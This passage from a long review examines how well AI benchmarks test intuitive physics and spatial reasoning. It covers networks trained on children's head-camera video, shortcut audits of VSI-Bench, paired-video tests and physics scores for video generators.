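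The models' scores do not show how they reach their answers. The answers for the main set have been public since 2025, so a newer model could have been trained on them. Scores on the held-out set would remove that doubt, but Villar-Corrales and colleagues report none.

### Training on what children see

V-JEPA learned from videos that adults chose to film, but a network might learn more about physics from a child's own view of the world. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on such video in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. They used SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of video from cameras worn on three children's heads. The recordings cover ages 6 to 32 months, at about two hours a week, and include the children crawling, sitting and being held at home.

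The network scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three other networks scored nearly the same, and their training differed enormously.

| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional video | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours of mixed video | 52% |

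With 506 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 46% and 54%, so these scores can't be used to rank the networks. Su and colleagues also chose the context length that gave the best accuracy for each condition, which makes the networks' failure more convincing.

This amount of head-camera video was not enough for this network to pass this test, but that does not show that a child's view is a poor source of physical knowledge. Every network failed, including one trained on thousands of times as much video, so the test could not have revealed any difference between kinds of training. An easier benchmark that some networks pass would be more informative.

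The amount of training also differed. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) reports that the saved file for the head-camera network records enough training steps to process about 260 hours of video. The network that Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of instructional video went through it about 2,000 times, so it processed roughly a thousand times as much. The children in SAYCam were at least six months old when filming began, so the footage does not show what a two-month-old sees, and infants already respond to many physical violations by six months.

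Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam is far smaller than a child's real experience. They suggest that children may learn physics partly by relating what they see to how they move, and that future networks should receive movement data as well. This is reasonable, but their experiment does not test it, because none of the networks received such data. Infants also respond to some violations at two and a half months, before they can crawl or pick things up. If action is essential, simple actions such as turning the head would have to be enough to produce that early knowledge.

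Su and colleagues also plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos, one that every V-JEPA network got right and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. Whether a network is scored as correct therefore depends on a tiny difference in average surprise, which could come from anywhere in the video.

### Whether surprise arises where the rule is broken

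Xu and Cai, two psychologists at the University of Miami, tested whether a network's surprise occurs at the place and time of the impossible event. If a ball vanishes, a network that predicted it would persist should make its extra errors where the ball ought to be, at the moment its absence becomes visible. A surprise score averaged over the whole picture doesn't test this, because errors elsewhere can also make it higher for the impossible video.

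They first marked the evidence of each violation. The violation begins at the first frame in which the relevant object looks different in the two matched videos. From then on, the violation region consists of the pixels where the object's outline in one video does not match its outline in the other. Xu and Cai then computed two scores from V-JEPA's errors on small patches of the video:

global score = average of (error on impossible − error on possible) over all predicted patches

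local score = the same average over patches in the violation region only

They also tried a version that was limited to the right time but covered the whole picture. The videos came from the original IntPhys and from Physical Concepts, which DeepMind made for PLATO.

The test included four networks. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are large networks trained on general video. The other two were trained on head-camera video, one by Su and colleagues and a new one by Xu and Cai, who used BabyView, a larger collection of about 868 hours.

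The two scores can contradict each other. In one pair, an early version of the BabyView network had a correct local score of +0.069 but a global score of −0.017, because errors elsewhere in the picture outweighed the response to the violation. In another pair, the global score was correct at +0.0007 but the local score was −0.032, so the network was marked correct even though its errors at the violation went in the wrong direction. The same network's results across all 150 pairs from Physical Concepts were as follows.

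| | Local score right | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Global score right** | 47 | 19 |
| **Global score wrong** | 24 | 60 |

The global and local scores disagree on 43 pairs, or 29%. Of the 66 pairs that the global score counts as correct, 19 are not supported by the local score at the place where the rule was broken. But the network was right on only 44% of pairs by the global score and 47% by the local one, so it had not learned to tell the videos apart. Because both results are near chance, the disagreement is weak evidence about a network that passes the test.

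The head-camera network from Su and colleagues is a better example because it appeared to pass one test, continuity, where it scored about 80% globally but 54% locally. Most of its apparent success therefore came from outside the violation region. The large V-JEPA network's score on the same concept rose from about 68% globally to 73% locally. If the 150 pairs are divided evenly among the five concepts, each percentage would be based on 30 pairs. The drop would then be about eight pairs, which is hard to dismiss, and the rise only one or two.

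Both large networks kept fairly high local scores on whether objects keep their features. All four networks scored below 50% on directional inertia by both measures. In one example from IntPhys, three of the four made larger errors at the violation region in the possible video than in the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect the possible video was harder to predict because the object moved only in that video, but they say this needs further testing.

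A low local score does not prove that a network used a shortcut. V-JEPA's target code for each patch draws on the whole clip, so a vanished ball could change the codes for patches some distance away. The local score also concentrates on the pixels that differ between the two videos. If one video shows a moving ball there and the other an empty floor, the ball may be harder to predict whether or not it belongs there. Xu and Cai recommend reporting the local score as a complement to the global one. On the original IntPhys, the two kinds of score differ in more than the area they cover, because only the global score uses a sliding window.

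Xu and Cai also tracked the BabyView network during training. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% partway through and 89% at the end. Since an untrained network can reach 89%, agreement between the scores is not evidence of knowledge. The local response grew stronger over training, while accuracy stayed near 50% on Physical Concepts and rose only to the mid-50s on IntPhys. They measured the strength of the local response only in pairs that both scores got right, so it would also have grown if all the network's differences, right and wrong, had become larger.

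Total looking time in infants has a similar weakness, because it does not show which part of a display held the child's attention. Xu and Cai cite an eye-tracking study by Yeung and colleagues (2016) that found a response in where infants looked that did not appear in their total looking time.

### Alternatives to prediction error

A different measure might reveal knowledge that prediction error misses. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes of the internal layers of video generators and networks such as V-JEPA 2 were right about 55–68% of the time on single videos from IntPhys 2. This is somewhat better than the surprise scores but well below what the same probes achieved on the original IntPhys, so the choice of measure does not explain most of the failure.

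In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) use a network trained only on still images instead of a model trained to predict video. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, so a video becomes a path through an abstract space. The researchers expect the path to be smooth when events are possible and to bend or jump when something impossible happens. They measure this with statistics such as changes in speed and the angle between successive steps.

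Four such networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2's best published score. Combining them by majority vote gave 77.5%, and using the most confident network's answer gave 93.3%, close to the human score. If the 93.3% figure is right, a method with no memory of hidden objects can nearly solve IntPhys 2, so a high score on it would be poor evidence of intuitive physics.

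There are good reasons to doubt that figure. If a pair counted as correct whenever any of the four networks was right, coin-flipping alone would give 93.75%. On four small sets with 18 pairs in total, the single networks were right on 9 to 11 pairs each, while the combined rule was right on all 18, which would be remarkable for a rule that has to choose without knowing the answer. The published breakdown is also inconsistent, since one network scores 61.7% overall but between 50% and 53% at every level of difficulty. Internò and colleagues also picked the layer of each network that worked best on IntPhys 2, which is another case of selection after seeing the scores.

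The single-network results are still relevant to the choice of measure. When Internò and colleagues applied their method to V-JEPA 2's internal codes, it scored 59.5%, with a margin of about five points, which is no clear improvement on prediction error. On LikePhys, a benchmark with simpler simulated scenes, the still-image networks scored 78–81%. Smoothness is a simple explanation for such results, and Internò and colleagues do not claim that the networks represent physics. Their statistics give a video the same score when it runs backwards, so they cannot distinguish a falling object from a rising one. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* likewise warns that benchmark accuracy does not fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow changes over time.

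Villar-Corrales and colleagues introduced IntPhys-X with their model, and it allows a closer comparison of measures. Each item has either one sound and two videos or one video and two sounds, and the model has to pick the option that comes from the same event. For example, one option might have two drum strikes and the other three. Choosing correctly requires both the sound and the video, so a blind baseline can do no better than chance.

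Villar-Corrales and colleagues scored AVJ-WM by how well each option's sound helped it predict the pictures and how well the pictures helped it predict the sound. They scored JEP-AV, the network that supplies AVJ-WM's internal codes, by how similar its codes for the sound and the pictures were.

| Task | JEP-AV, similarity | AVJ-WM, prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, real recordings | 76.9% | 80.7% |
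| Synchronization, real recordings | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| Counting, synthetic clips | 74.2% | 48.0% |
| Synchronization, synthetic clips | 83.7% | 43.5% |

Prediction error gave the better result on real recordings. It gave no signal on synthetic clips, which look unlike AVJ-WM's training videos, although the underlying codes clearly contained the information. AVJ-WM also adds a separately trained predictor, so the comparison involves more than a change of measure. The results still show how a network can fail a surprise test because its predictions break down in unfamiliar scenes, even when its codes contain the information being tested. Infant-style benchmarks usually use synthetic videos too.

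Measuring prediction error instead of written answers does not always help. In the hardest task in IntPhys-X, a ball is hidden under one of three cups. The model first learns from a video which sound goes with which movement, then hears a series of sounds and has to work out where the cups end up. People are right 84% of the time, while AVJ-WM, scored by its prediction error, and Gemini-4 Argon, scored by its written answers, are both right 51% of the time.

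## Multimodal language models that answer spatial questions without using the video

Tests of spatial or physical understanding ask multimodal language models written questions about a video, but a model can sometimes answer from the question alone. For example, a model asked how tall a refrigerator is can give the height of an ordinary refrigerator and ignore the video. The typical height then acts like a low-level confound in an infant display.

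To check whether a model uses the video, researchers usually remove it and ask the same questions, which gives a score called the blind baseline. VSI-Bench, a test about videos of rooms, shows that this check can miss much of a model's failure to use the video.

### Eight kinds of question about a room

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, December 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Four types of question concern layout: how many objects of a kind there are, which object is nearest to another, in which direction an object lies from a given standpoint, and which turns make up a route. Three ask for a measurement: the size of an object, the size of the room or the distance between two objects. The last asks in what order objects appear in the video. People wrote the route questions, and software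 generated the rest from templates and existing 3D scans.

Most layout questions and the order questions are multiple choice. For counts and measurements, a near miss earns part of the mark:

relative error = |answer − true value| / true value

score = share of the ten limits 5%, 10%, …, 50% that are larger than the relative error

If two objects are 2.5 metres apart and a model answers 2.1, the error is 16%. Seven of the ten error limits are larger than that, so the score is 0.7.

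On a sample of 400 questions, people averaged 79%, 33 points more than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. People scored between 94% and 100% on layout and order. Gemini came closest to people on measurements, and Yang and colleagues suggested that language models may be relatively strong at estimating quantities. A simpler explanation is that rooms and furniture have typical sizes, which a model could guess without using the video. Seven of the 12 open models scored below 34%, the baseline for always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

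### Training a model on the test

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, audited VSI-Bench and several other tests. Three of them had helped to build VSI-Bench. They began with the usual check and gave the questions, without the videos, to Qwen2-7B, a small language model that reads only text. It scored 24.7%, which looks reassuring. But a model that has practised on similar questions may know regularities of the test that an unpractised model does not. The audit measures these in four steps:

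1. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train the text-only model on the questions and correct answers in four parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, whose answers it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one left out.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The average score shows how much of the test a model can learn to answer without the video, and the individual scores show which questions can be answered this way.

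| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

After training, the blind model scored nearly as high on VSI-Bench as Gemini 1.5 Pro had with the videos, though Gemini had not been given the correct answers to the other questions. The audit also reveals a difference between benchmarks that the usual check misses. MMStar's designers chose its questions to require vision. Before training, the blind model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its MMStar score by 5.4 points and its VSI-Bench multiple-choice score by 13.6.

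MMMU, which tests academic subjects with pictures, has a different weakness. Training did not improve accuracy, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to what GPT-4o already knew.

Several questions can concern the same room, so randomly dividing questions between the training and test sets might let the model use what it learned about a room from one question to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room together, the gain on VSI-Bench was still 17.0 points. Much of what the model learned must therefore hold across rooms. For example, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which uses still pictures, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them.

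### The length of a dishwasher

Some VSI-Bench questions ask for an object's longest dimension in centimetres. The dishwashers in the test average 90.4 centimetres, with a standard deviation of only 3.4. A model that always answered 90 would get full marks for a dishwasher of 93.8 centimetres, one standard deviation above the average, because the error is 4.1%. For one of 97.2 centimetres, the error is 7.4% and the model would score 0.9.

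The same strategy fails with ceiling lights, which average 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8. An answer of 72 scores 0.2 for a light one standard deviation above the mean (127.6 centimetres) and 0 for a light one standard deviation below it (16 centimetres).

Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a large set of simple decision trees, on features such as the average size of each kind of object in the training parts. It scored 61.4% on the size questions, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. Almost all of its success came from the average-size feature.

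### Removing the questions that need no video

Brown and colleagues then wrote filters for each type of question, such as one that drops questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The researchers tested the effect on LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, before and after it trained on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, built from the same templates.

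| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test, before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| Full test, after training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Reduced test, before training | 31.3% | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| Reduced test, after training | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |

On the full test, training raised the score with video by 20.4 points and the score without video by 18.8. A researcher who saw only the score with video might conclude that the model had learned a great deal about space, when it could have made most of that gain from text. On the reduced test, training added 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without.

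The filters were meant to lower the blind score, so the change in the gap between the scores with and without the video is more informative. For the trained model, the gap rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing 54% of the questions at random left it at 12.4 on average, so the change depends on which questions the filters removed. The published averages also imply that the trained model scored about 64% on the removed questions with the video and 56% without it. The video therefore added fewer than nine points on those questions, about half as much as on the remaining ones.

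Among the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested, the gap grew most for the trained LLaVA-Video and for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, and by about two points or less for the others. The reduced test has a different mix of questions, because the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Automatically removing questions based on the random forest's scores widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the audit on the reduced test, so they do not know how many shortcuts it still contains.

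### When a typical size is a good answer

A defender of the models could argue that using prior knowledge of typical sizes is part of the skill rather than cheating. Yang and colleagues include such knowledge in their own account of spatial reasoning. For example, someone who knows that a drinks can is about 12 centimetres tall can use it to estimate the size of an object beside it.

Standard statistics supports the defender up to a point. The best estimate of a size combines what the observer sees with what is usual:

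best estimate = w × measured size + (1 − w) × typical size

w = (spread of sizes)² / ((spread of sizes)² + (measurement error)²)

If measurements from the video have a standard error of 15 centimetres, w is 0.05 for a dishwasher and 0.93 for a ceiling light. An expert would almost ignore the video when judging the dishwasher and rely on it when judging the light. Answering 90 centimetres for the dishwasher is therefore sensible, but getting the question right that way is almost no evidence that the model can measure what it sees.

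Relying on an object's typical size is defensible if the model departs from it when the video shows something unusual. That defence does not cover patterns that come from how the test was built. VSI-Bench's counting questions leave out objects that occur only once in a scene, so two is the smallest possible count, and it is also the most common. *ReVSI* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that answering "2" every time scores 62% on these questions. This is higher than the share of questions whose answer is 2, because answering "2" earns partial credit of 0.4 when the true count is three.

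Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the test to reduce these shortcuts. They excluded objects of nearly fixed size, such as toilets and beds, chose unusual examples of others, and added some questions where the correct count is one. They also removed every frame that contained the object in question, so the correct count was zero. This control resembles taking away the box in the rotating-screen experiment. In a second control, they replaced all the frames with black ones and asked about size. Several models, including InternVL3.5, still scored surprisingly well in such controls, and models with special spatial training often counted objects that were not there.

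The result with missing objects is stronger evidence against the models than the result with black frames. If every frame is black, the best a model can do is give the typical size, so a high score reflects a fault in the questions. A model that counts two chairs in a video without any has failed to use the video. The wording may cause part of this error, though, because asking how many chairs there are implies that there are some.

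VSI-Bench was also unfair to some models. Zhang and colleagues found wrong object labels and impossible sizes in the scans used to produce the answers. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of each video, and the object a question is about may appear in none of them. On the corrected test, every commercial model they evaluated scored about the same as before or better, while open models' scores fell by up to 40%.

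### Scores in late 2026

Scores on VSI-Bench have since come close to the human average. *Render to Reason* (2026), *SpatialSpeak* (2026) and *SpatialMind* (2026) describe models trained specifically for spatial tasks. *SpaceMCP* (2026) instead connects a small Gemini model to tools that measure the scene. In *S-Agent 2.0*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave similar tools to a stronger Gemini model and tested it on ReVSI and on MMSI-Bench, whose questions are about several photographs of one scene.

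| Test | Model | Reported | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Qwen3-VL with *Render to Reason* training | October 2026 | 75.3% | 79% |
| VSI-Bench | *SpatialSpeak*, 4B | September 2026 | 73.0% | 79% |
| VSI-Bench | *SpatialMind*, 10B | November 2026 | 72.3% | 79% |
| VSI-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with tools | November 2026 | 71.8% | 79% |
| ReVSI | Gemini 3.8 Flash | October 2026 | 80.9% | – |
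| ReVSI | Gemini 3.8 Flash with tools | October 2026 | 90.5% | – |
| MMSI-Bench | GPT-6 | October 2026 | 71.0% | 97% |
| MMSI-Bench | Gemini 3.8 Flash with tools | October 2026 | 74.1% | 97% |

The audit is a reason for caution about the trained models, because *SpatialSpeak* used training data from the team behind Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind score of the seven audited models (46.9%). Blind scores for the newer models would show how much of their lead depends on the video.

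*Ouroboros-Spatial* (June 2026) reports that its larger model scored 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 57.0% on the reduced version that Brown and colleagues released, and presents the small drop as evidence of real spatial understanding. The 6.3-point drop is close to the 5.4 points that LLaVA-Video lost before any spatial training, which suggests that the *Ouroboros-Spatial* model depends little on the removed shortcuts. Scoring the model without the video would test the claim directly.

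Reliance on typical sizes cannot easily explain the results with tools, because the tools measure the actual scene. *SpaceMCP* reports 88.3% on distances between objects, while no other model in its comparison exceeded 53.4%. Its score on counting was only 46.2%, compared with 82.1% for VST-7B, a model with spatial training. VST-7B may have scored higher because "2" is a common answer, or the tools may count badly.

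A system with good tools can still give wrong answers. Gong and colleagues examined an earlier system's failures and found that it often had the correct measurement but misread it, for instance by reversing the direction of a rotation. As with the toddlers who lost track of the right door, a wrong final answer does not show which step failed.

General models have improved quickly even without tools. On MMSI-Bench, Gong and colleagues list scores of 41.9% for GPT-5.4, 53.2% for GPT-5.6 and 71.0% for GPT-6, and OpenAI's and Google's newest models have made similar progress on IntPhys 2. A 2025 model's failure is therefore poor evidence about current models. However, *Perception Test 2026* (2026), published in October, still ranks frontier models below the average person, especially on spatial tasks.

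### The same question with opposite answers

Testing a model without the video reveals shortcuts in the text but misses those in the images, such as answering a question about movement from one informative frame. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) recommends two more baselines to detect these visual shortcuts, one with a single frame and one with the frames shuffled. Such checks are becoming more systematic, and *Video-Index* (2026) describes an audit of 115 video benchmarks.

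Researchers can also build the control into the test. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) does this with MVP, the benchmark in which two nearly identical videos share a question but need opposite answers. It has about 55,000 multiple-choice items, and a model gets credit only if it is right about both videos in a pair. A model that ignores the videos therefore scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

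In June 2025, people scored 92.9% on the video pairs and the best open model scored 40.2%. The share of pairs the model understood, k, depends on how it answered the rest. If it guessed independently on each video, the correction for guessing used for the toddlers' four doors gives a k of about 0.20. If it gave the same answer to both videos, it got none of those pairs right, and k is 0.40. Ordinary scoring, which counts each video separately, would have given the model 60% in the first case and 70% in the second, so pair scoring removes much of the credit for lucky guesses and repeated answers.

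Pairing videos does not remove every shortcut. Software matched the videos in Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), so a pair may contain visual differences other than the intended one, though Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* describes the differences as minimal. Some of the videos come from the original IntPhys, where a change in image noise marks the impossible ones. Less than a quarter of MVP's items concern intuitive physics and collisions. Many of the others show people or robots handling objects, and a model may be able to answer them just by seeing what happened.

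*TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of videos that have the same static content and differ only in timing. It asks complementary questions about them so that a model can't score better by favoring one answer. In February 2026, the best of more than 20 models was right about both videos in 48.2% of cases, compared with 98.2% for people. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

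### Pictures altered to reverse the answer

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, from object permanence to tool use. People averaged 87%, OpenAI's o1 75% and GPT-4o 69%. Unlike a child, GPT-4o did much better on tool use (97%, compared with 92% for people) than on object permanence (53%, compared with 88%).

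Li and colleagues tested whether correct answers came from understanding by altering 45 of the items so that the same question had the opposite answer, a method they call concept hacking. In one original item, a bridge seems to narrow with distance, and the viewer has to recognize this as an effect of perspective. A model that had learned only that bridges in photographs keep their width could answer this item correctly, but it would fail on an altered picture where that answer is wrong.

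| Original item | Altered item | Interpretation by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | No core knowledge, right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | No core knowledge |

One pair cannot support such a label, because a model that guesses between two options gets both items right a quarter of the time. The results across all 45 pairs are more informative, with GPT-4o doing well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered items. If the altered pictures had only confused the model, its score should have fallen to about chance, so the lower score suggests that it kept giving the usual answer to an unusual picture. The test is similar to the infant experiment in which adding a third item reversed which division infants looked at longer, except that GPT-4o's answers did not reverse.

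Most models scored above chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did equally well on both. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts instead of gaining understanding. Their data support this only weakly, because they report no simple relation between a model's size and its vulnerability to the altered items. With 45 items and two options each, guessing alone would produce scores from about 35% to 65%, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

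Some of the failures may also reflect performance rather than competence. When Li and colleagues put a short description of the relevant concept before the question, accuracy rose by more than six points on average. They suggest the description helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. The newest models in their study date from early 2025, so the results do not show how GPT-6 or Gemini 4 would respond to the altered pictures.

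### Correct answers and human answers

A model can judge a scene correctly without judging it as people do. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) measured both how accurate models' judgments were and how closely they matched people's. They tested five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, which were among the strongest available in 2023 and early 2024.

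One task used photographs of wooden block towers. To check that the models could see the picture, they were first asked to name the colours of the background and blocks. They then judged whether the tower was stable. GPT-4V did slightly better than chance (p = 0.028), while Claude 3's small advantage over chance was not significant (p = 0.078). People judged stability correctly only 65.6% of the time.

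People make so many mistakes here that a model with perfect physics would disagree with the average person about a third of the towers. To judge as people do, a model must also make the mistakes they make. GPT-4V was the only model whose stability judgements were related to people's, with an R² of 0.066, where 1 would be a perfect match. The R² between individual people and the group's average was 0.354.

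In a second task, the models saw a pile of blocks and estimated how many would fall if someone removed one of them. GPT-4V and a smaller model, Fuyu-8B, came close to human performance. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible that block was for the stability of the others. Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 for every picture, and two other models always answered 50. GPT-4V's ratings varied but had little relation to people's (R² = 0.027, compared with 0.268 between people).

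In a third task, about colliding balls, the models rated whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. Fuyu's ratings were the closest to people's, with an R² of 0.185, while GPT-4V always answered 100. But when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked for the colour of the white background, Fuyu always answered "pink", probably because the question mentioned a pink gate. Because Fuyu could not report the background colour, its partial agreement with people is weak evidence of causal reasoning.

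## Video generators that produce physical events and models that judge them

A video generator produces a video from a written instruction, often with an opening image. If the image shows the first domino in a row tipping over, the generator has to produce what happens next, so its output contains a physical prediction. A good prediction may not depend on knowing any physics, although some researchers infer from realistic output that these systems have learned how the world works. Bad predictions may also come from the demands of the task, as with toddlers who search behind the wrong door.

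### Twelve attempts with Veo 3

The strongest recent version of the claim comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the company's video generator, Veo 3, an image and an instruction for each of 62 tasks and generated twelve videos per task. The tasks included tracing edges and showing which objects float, how air resistance affects a fall and what catches fire. The researchers conclude that Veo 3 has some grasp of physics and that video generators are becoming general-purpose vision systems.

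Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 has the ability. This is a fair standard where luck seldom succeeds. On 5×5 mazes, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. If all the mazes were equally hard, the success rate p of a single attempt would follow from

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78

which gives p = 0.14. The standard is too lenient for an event with only two likely outcomes. A generator that made objects float or sink at random would be right at least once in twelve videos more than 99.9% of the time. The study also measured seven tasks on a larger scale, but none of them concerns physics.

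The prompt can also supply the answer. Veo's software passes each prompt through a language model, which probably solved the study's Sudoku puzzles. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes, but they describe no such check for the physical examples. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes the general point that an apple may fall in a generated video because the prompt described it falling.

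Researchers disagree about where this work leads. According to The Decoder's *DeepMind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are*, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis predicts that video generators could become "world models", simulations consistent enough for other AI systems to learn from. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called the approach a dead end and preferred predictive networks such as V-JEPA 2. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says generators learn physical principles implicitly. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws.

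### Filmed experiments with a known ending

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) compares generated videos with footage of 66 real experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of footage, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to produce the next five seconds. Most generators also receive a description that does not reveal the outcome. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a row of dominoes, so a generator that has learned only how domino videos usually go will show the whole row falling.

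Their Physics-IQ score depends mainly on where things move:

overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

If a real ball sweeps through 100 pixels and a generated ball through 100, and 50 of those pixels are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. One version of this measure ignores timing, another compares the videos frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much movement occurs in each place. The score divides each overlap by the overlap between the two real takes, averages the results and subtracts a penalty for differences in pixel values, so a second real take scores 100.

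The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, yet its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video out of a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora and up to 86.9% for other models. Realistic frames can still show an impossible event. When Runway Gen 3 was asked to continue a video of a burning match being lowered into water, it made a candle appear from nowhere, and the match lit the candle.

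Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics score (p = 0.249), but with eight models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.71 would have been significant. Sora also tended to cut to a new shot, which lowers the score whatever the objects do. The results show that a convincing video can have a poor physics score, but eight models are too few to show that realism and physics score are unrelated.

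### Unclear prompts and stray movement

*Physics-IQ Verified*, a 2026 audit, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and movement that was not part of the physical effect in 59. The auditors rewrote the prompts, excluded the stray movement from the comparison and ran six newer generators four times each. The table shows the average scores under the original formula.

| Generator | Original prompts | Better prompts | Better prompts, stray movement removed |
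|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 29.3 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 33.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Sora 2's score doubled with better prompts, largely because the camera moved less. The experiments were the same, so much of its original low score reflected how it handled instructions. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third.

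A product's score may not stay valid, even if its name stays the same. In October 2025, a single run of Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the original prompts, but the runs in April 2026 averaged 12.7. The pixel error was about eight times as large in April. More camera movement would have that effect, but other changes to the product could too. By June 2026, the highest published score on the original test was 62.6, for a generator guided by a separate world model.

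### Inside and outside the training range

Companies seldom disclose their training videos, so Physics-IQ cannot show how unfamiliar its experiments are to a generator. Bingyi Kang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by training generators on simulated two-dimensional scenes. The generators predicted movement almost perfectly within the range of their training and failed outside it. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, larger models did not fix this, and the generators imitated the nearest training example.

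Suppose a generator has trained on balls that roll at 1 to 2 metres a second and at 4 to 5. If a new video opens with a ball rolling at 3, a network that has learned inertia will keep it at 3, while one that copies its training examples will slow it towards 2 or speed it up towards 4. Such a change in speed is evidence of copying, because errors in drawing the ball would not be expected to favour the familiar speeds.

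Newer studies have found both failure and success outside the training range. In *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a network that predicts the results of actions did well on familiar conditions in all four physics categories and consistently worse on unfamiliar ones. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators trained to draw two to seven circles drew every trained number correctly, but were right only 52.5% of the time on average for zero, one, eight and nine. Results differed greatly between training runs, and one of the three networks failed on every new number except zero.

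*ViDecide* (2026) is the best evidence that video generators can succeed outside their training range, although it concerns puzzles rather than physics. It trained generators on box-pushing puzzles with up to three boxes and path-drawing puzzles on boards up to 8×8, then tested them with more boxes and on 9×9 boards. A version that generated the whole video at once solved almost none of the larger puzzles, while one that generated frames one after another solved 32–51% of them, rising to 38–74% with further training. Success outside the training range may therefore depend on how a network generates video.

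### Measuring what a generator prefers

Researchers can also give a generator a violation-of-expectation test. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from video. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, used this skill to estimate how likely a generator considers a finished video. They add known noise to the video and have the network estimate that noise:

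error(video) = average of (added noise − estimated noise)²

A smaller error is treated as a sign of higher likelihood. A model's preference error is the share of matched pairs in which the possible video does not have the smaller error, so random guessing would give a preference error of 50%.

The pairs cover 12 simulated scenes. The best of 12 generators, Hunyuan, had an average preference error of 43.6%. It did well on a swinging pendulum (21.7%) and badly on waving cloth (77.1%). The published percentages imply 50 to 90 pairs per scene. With 60 independent pairs, guessing would usually give an error between 37% and 63%. No model's error was below that range on a ball dropped onto the floor.

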